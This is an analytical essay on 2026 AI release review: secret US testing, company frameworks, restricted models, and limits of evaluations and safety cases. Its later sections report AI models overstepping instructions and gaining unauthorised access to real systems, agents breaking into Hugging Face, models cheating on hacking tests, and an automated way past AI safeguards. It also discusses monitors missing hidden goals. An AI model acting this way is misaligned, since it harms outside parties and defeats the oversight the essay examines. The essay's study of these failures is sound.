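The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A few days before they finished, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it could clear up weeks of uncertainty about how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had met the deadline. But the government did not publish the framework.

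Large AI companies have read the secret US framework for evaluating AI models, but open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, were mostly left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the government's records and received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

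The criteria may be fairly clear to OpenAI but unknown to a start-up. Open-source developers arguably need to know them most, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that offers its model only over the internet, by contrast, can switch it off if officials object after the launch.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. US officials have reportedly asked companies to let American agencies test new models before the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release. If each government needs three weeks, testing one after the other takes six weeks instead of the three needed for simultaneous testing. A developer in a hurry might give the British testers less time or skip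 them, and could then miss a problem that the Americans had overlooked.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke at the signing about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

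The accord had no dates until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

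The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and no release has to wait for the audit. The accord therefore probably does not delay models, but it does not yet give anyone assurance about a particular model. It could do more later if the auditors publish their findings and large customers start to ask for them.

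### State and European law

Three US states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers, and none requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

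The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but does not approve models in advance. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's safety practices fit both this code and the California law.

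| Regime | Clear criteria | Fixed timing | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No; the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | Up to 30 days of government access, with no limit on later steps | None in the order, though officials have restricted models in other ways |
| White House Accord | No; companies set internal standards | Dates for hiring auditors, none for finishing audits | None |
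| State laws | Yes for documents and incident reports, no for how safe a model must be | Deadlines for reporting incidents, no review period | None |
| EU AI Act | Partly; published duties and a code, with much left to judgement | No waiting period | Only after release |
| Company frameworks | Partly; most publish danger thresholds | None | Yes, for the company's own leaders |

### Models that companies held back

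In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own systems. No law or official required Anthropic to restrict access. According to eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*, the government reviews then under discussion might not have allowed officials to block a launch.

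*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later study by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos's ability to exploit security flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction gave defenders a head start of some value, though nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented.

OpenAI made a similar decision in August about a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" and slowed the model's development until it had better safeguards. OpenAI told the government about the delay, but made the decision itself. A few weeks earlier, AI agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, though Astra was not involved.

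OpenAI said that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These pauses show one limit of testing before release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a review at release would have come too late.

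By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards OpenAI required for release. Two days later Axios reported that the release was close, so the safeguards took about a month of work after the August announcement. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

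OpenAI never released the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

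OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra instead by 19 November. They waited roughly a month or two longer but got a newer model, so the delay in access to a given level of ability was probably shorter than the gap between the two dates.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. The claim is believable because, although a developer benefits from looking careful, it loses sales by holding back a finished model.

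### Models that the government restricted

Claude Fable 5 is the best example of safeguards making a release possible. Anthropic launched it for general use on 9 June 2026, about two months after refusing to release Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Whether the safeguards sped up this release depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic had already shown that it would not sell such a model without safeguards, so having them allowed it to release the model sooner. Compared with a less cautious company, which might have sold Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic's review delayed the release by two months.

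Within days of the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. Rasser puts the interruption at 18 days. Anthropic had met its own conditions for release but could not have known what conditions the government would set.

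OpenAI had the same problem that month. The administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and OpenAI agreed to offer it only to customers officials had approved. The request may have been hard to refuse. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval. Altman told staff he hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks, and OpenAI said publicly it did not want the process to become "the long-term default".

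*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. In practice the government could refuse access, but developers had no published criteria or deadline to plan around.

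| Model | What happened in 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to selected organisations from April | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Released with safeguards on 9 June, offline within days | Anthropic released it; the government forced the interruption |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline in June, then back for a small group | The government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited to approved customers in June | OpenAI, at the government's request |
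| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed in August, released with stronger safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | OpenAI |

The June restrictions could also discourage developers from reporting dangers, since a frank warning might lead to more restrictions. According to O'Brien, some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. The investor David Sacks complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come to Washington in April and said he had created a cyber weapon. OpenAI still told officials about Astra in August.

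### Whether the new review was faster than the old one

Astra was among the first models to go through the voluntary review after the agencies finished the framework. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A review before launch may well be better for a company than an order to switch a model off afterwards. If the alternative was a repeat of June's events, a known procedure with a 30-day window could get models to the public sooner.

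The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI had already slowed Astra for its own reasons, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the government's review lengthened or shortened the wait. Lutnick was also interviewing Altman at an event shortly before a launch that Lutnick's department could make difficult. To test the claim, researchers would need the dates on which several developers submitted their models, finished their own safety work, heard from the government and released the models.

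Review might also speed up purchases of a model after its release. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that even a voluntary federal review could accelerate buying from companies with mature governance. He said big businesses already prefer suppliers that can show disciplined testing. This is a forecast, and it is partly about which suppliers would gain. Customers who only switched from one AI company to another would not be adopting AI any sooner.

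### Company frameworks as conditions for release

The companies' own decisions followed written policies, at least at OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies describe capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would be dangerous without stronger protection. Developers test a model against these thresholds to find out which safeguards it needs.

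OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. If a model reaches "High", the company may not release it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

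A framework like this turns a vague worry into specific tasks. Once OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its staff knew that they had to strengthen the safeguards and that the company would release the model when they had done so. Without a framework, managers might have dropped the model or ignored the warning. Supporters of clear reviews describe this mechanism, and OpenAI itself argues that safety "is what allows progress to go further".

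The thresholds are clearer than the conditions for passing, because sensible people could disagree about when a risk is sufficiently small, much as Pentagon officials can disagree about what counts as "appropriate" human judgment. The managers who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue.

Competition could also weaken the conditions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). If every company used such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

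### Rules that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement against the company cited this change.

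Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little to stop its rivals from building models. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and a company that can withdraw the promise at that point has told outsiders only what it currently intends to do.

The law does little to prevent such changes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a revised framework and their reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly, but they may still weaken it. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August as part of a general tightening after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

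Companies have sometimes held models back even when they could rewrite their own rules. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after dropping its pause commitments, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although its framework let managers make the final decision. But both delays were fairly short, and both companies had other products to sell. It is harder to say what either would do if holding back a model meant losing most of its customers to a competitor.

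### What a window without a power to refuse can do

When the government can test a model for a fixed period but cannot block its release, the testing could act as a check if developers fix the problems it finds, or as a formality if they release the model regardless. It can also serve as an endorsement if buyers treat "tested by the government" as a pass.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Testers recognise 15 of the dangerous ones and raise no false alarms.

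| What follows | Models released | Dangerous models released | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government refuses all 15 | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Developers fix 10 and release the other 5 anyway | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Developers ignore the findings | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The testers are equally good in all three cases. A customer who knows only that the government tested a model cannot tell which case applies, and may mistake the 20% risk for the 6% one. The order's review also covers only hacking, so a model could do well in it and still behave badly in other ways.

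Brundage and colleagues report that developers fix some of what government testers find, so voluntary testing seems to be more than a formality. The review under Executive Order 14409 might become an empty endorsement if companies advertised it while the results stayed secret. Publishing what the testers checked, and whether the developer fixed what they found, would help customers without revealing how to carry out an attack.

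After June, developers also know that officials may act against a model even though the order gives them no authority to refuse it. A company that fears this will treat the voluntary window as compulsory, which makes the review a real check, and perhaps a strict one. But because the criteria are secret, a company cannot design a model to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials refuse a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company.

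### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would give the government legal power to block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the proposals as of 4 December, when none was law.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
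- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to approval regulation and the most likely to delay every model it covers. The default outcome if the regulator does nothing matters as much as its power to refuse. If models are approved automatically after a set period, as drugs were after 60 days under the 1938 drug law, the regulator has to find the danger before the period ends. Without automatic approval, a staff shortage alone can delay a safe model.

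A power to block releases without binding standards, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be more flexible when the technology changes quickly, but it would leave developers unsure what to build for unless the regulator published detailed criteria. Developers had that problem in June 2026, although a regulator acting under a statute would at least have to explain its decisions to a court.

The SAFE AI Act could catch problems earlier, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before the company used it internally or prepared to sell it. They could also test during development, which might shorten the wait before release. But the draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so faster deployment is not its supporters' main goal. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than an AI model typically stays current.

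None of the three would override stronger state laws. A developer that passed the federal review would still have to satisfy Illinois's auditors, and the European Commission if it sold the model in Europe.

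## Whether AI evaluations can justify an approval

Current tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that a model is safe. This is a problem for any law that requires approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would. If approval makes people adopt AI faster, review will make people safer only when reviewers catch nearly all the dangerous models, and nobody can yet estimate what share they would miss.

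### What a drug trial has that an AI test may lack

A drug trial tests a fixed product for a defined use. It looks for harms that doctors can measure, and statisticians can calculate how likely the trial is to miss one. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA's method depends on conditions like these, and that frontier AI models do not yet meet most of them.

A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, so researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model, however, can change after its test. Its developer may train it further, or a customer may connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new product. Requiring approval for every update would delay fixes, but exempting all updates could mean that soon nobody uses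 the version that was tested.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness at the dose on its label, but the same AI model may draft letters for one customer, write software for another and advise patients for a third. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for predicting misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

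Drug reviewers know that many drugs strain the liver. They have standard measurements of liver damage and decades of data on how often it leads to a transplant or death. The worst harms from AI have never happened, so there are no established warning signs to measure. Testers often rely on red teaming, in which they try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators use on financial firms. None of the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis assumed a large enough fall in house prices. Red teams likewise tend to test for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

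The error rate is also harder to calculate for an AI model than for a drug. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When testers send an AI model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all, the same calculation works only if those requests resemble the ones people will send after release. An attacker will keep looking for a wording that succeeds, and can share it. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day for a model that received a million harmful requests daily.

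A drug regulator can also see more of what companies do than an AI regulator could. A US drug company has to register a drug before testing it on people, and a drug that fails its trials mostly goes unused. A failed AI model can still do harm if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nothing similar exists for frontier AI. They consider the two greatest obstacles to FDA-style approval of AI models to be enforcement and, perhaps more important, the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

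### What could carry over from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Under a 1906 law, the US government could remove a harmful drug from the market but could not block it before it was sold. Congress began requiring approval in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Regulators could similarly use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn how to define a model and what to test.

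Some features of the AI industry would help a regulator. If only the largest companies can afford to train frontier models, the regulator will have few developers to watch. Training also uses so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice an unreported project. Standards might also rise across countries. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA, but they moved towards American standards instead of weakening them.

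The history of drug regulation also suggests that regulators can require approval before excellent tests exist. The 1938 law came a decade before the first modern randomised drug trial, and even a weak safety requirement would have stopped Massengill from selling a medicine that contained antifreeze. But the FDA had most of a century to learn from its mistakes, and it could take a bad drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell accept that gradual learning may fail if the first serious AI disaster is hard to recover from.

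### A test of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided some of the best evidence of what evaluations can now show. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

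Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that experts recommend for defending a real network. The models had to find a way in without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
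| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

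The December results do not show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect how the public version performs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might notice a 15-hour attack and stop it.

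The safeguards matter most for an approval, because a regulator would have to judge the product that customers get. AISI tested the model without its safeguards, which shows how much damage is possible if they fail, but not whether they will. In February 2026, AISI reported that it had found an automated way to get past the strongest AI defences.

The timing also limited the test's value to buyers. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model the following week, and the results came out about two weeks after that. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking at launch, and AISI said its results supported that rating.

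### Why safety is harder to prove than danger

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs are independent, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network. If another model failed all 12 runs, the same calculation would show that its true success rate could be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once and, at $168 per run, would spend less than $1,700.

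More runs would help. If the model failed about 300 times in a row, testers could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 1%. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer or a government could easily afford. But the runs would all use the same network, tools and instructions. An attacker may face a different network, have better tools or spend more on each attempt. AISI found in 2026 that giving models more computing power in tests changed their measured ability, so a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

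GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the choice of test can matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest, called "Elite". Yet it broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed. The targets were different, so both results can be right, but a regulator who had seen only the Elite score might have concluded that the model could not attack well-defended systems.

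Evidence that a model has an ability can be wrong too. AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability, and a model that finds a shortcut may get a score that overstates its ability. Testers can check for shortcuts by reading the record of what the model did, but they have no record of an attack the model could have carried out under other conditions.

OpenAI's approach to Astra offers one way to handle this uncertainty. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, it was strengthening safeguards before it knew whether the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A regulator could also treat a danger as present until tests made it unlikely. Reviewers would then miss fewer dangerous models but delay more safe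 ones, because the developers of safe models would also struggle to prove that a danger was absent.

### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

Companies can use many kinds of evidence to make a broader argument that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

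Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

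A company can be right that its models are safe without having good evidence for it. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a company's methods rate 95% of the safe ones as low-risk. If the methods also rate 70% of the dangerous ones as low-risk, a low-risk rating reduces the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.7%. If the methods rate just 10% of the dangerous ones as low-risk, the chance falls to 0.6%. A regulator needs to know how often the methods would miss a dangerous model, and can learn little about that from a correct rating of one safe model.

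An approval based on a model's limited capability should also end when capability grows. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released about three months later, did so in every completed run. A regulator who had approved Sol because it was not capable enough would have had no such reason to approve Astra. Regulators could specify in each approval the level of ability it is based on, and have it lapse when a new model or major update exceeds that level. Developers would then often need new approvals, and would lose some of the speed that a clear review is supposed to offer.

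The METR review appeared 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to, even though it was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would be in a stronger position than METR, since it could demand the underlying data and reject an application that left it out.

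METR had much more access for its next assessments of Anthropic, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have passed the level of ability the company had set as an early warning. A threshold is a poor criterion for approval if well-informed experts cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

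Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing the details could increase the risk METR was assessing. But customers who rely on the conclusion have to trust METR's judgement, and they would have to trust a regulator in the same way if it based an approval on secret evidence.

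### Safety cases and false assurance

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It breaks a general claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power, and AISI has been adapting them for AI since 2024. It has published a template for "inability" arguments, which try to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. A simple one might go like this:

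1. Criminals cannot use this model to break into a well-defended company network, because it lacks the ability.
2. Breaking in requires finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and moving between machines unnoticed.
3. The model failed tests of all these skills, although the testers gave it good tools and plenty of computing power.
4. A model that fails these tests would also fail against a real network.

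OpenAI could not make this argument for either Astra model after the December test. It would instead have to argue that safeguards stop criminals from using the ability, which requires evidence about the safeguards and about how hard people will try to bypass them.

Setting out an argument this way helps a reviewer find its weakest point. Anthropic's risk report is similar to a safety case, with eight main claims and a list of limitations. It claims that severe hidden misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which is close to what METR thought the evidence could not confidently establish.

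Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because the people who write them start with the conclusion and look for evidence to support it. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

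Numbers can make a weak safety case look precise. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal and a 10% chance that monitors would miss it. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1%, but this is correct only if monitors work as well against a model with a hidden goal as they do in general. If a model that can hide its goal from testers can usually hide it from monitors too, the monitors might miss it 90% of the time, and the risk would be 9%.

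A regulator could pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous, so that someone has a reason to look for evidence against approval. This would make a review longer and more expensive. It would work only if the team saw the same data as the developer, which METR's reviewers did not in October.

### Finding faults with imperfect tests

Supporters of testing can reply that an imperfect test still finds faults, including ones it wasn't designed to find, and that testers improve by using it. To measure how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, AISI asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, taking actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

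The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but has since changed. Eight weeks after reporting the incident, it published simulations designed to detect unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Testers had found a problem in one company's model and soon had a way to measure similar behaviour in another's, but the incident that revealed the problem had already harmed people outside the test.

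Outside review can also expose gaps in a company's own checks. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August staff gathering material for METR found records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

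These examples show that testing is worth doing, but a regulator would still need to estimate how many dangerous models get through. One way is to have two teams test the same models separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 serious faults and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first team's 20. If the second team also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

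This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for both teams to find, as the most dangerous ones may be. A regulator could also give testers a mix of ordinary models and models with deliberately planted faults, and count how many of those faults they catch. This would measure the testers' miss rate, at least for the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant. AISI has used a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that hide their abilities.
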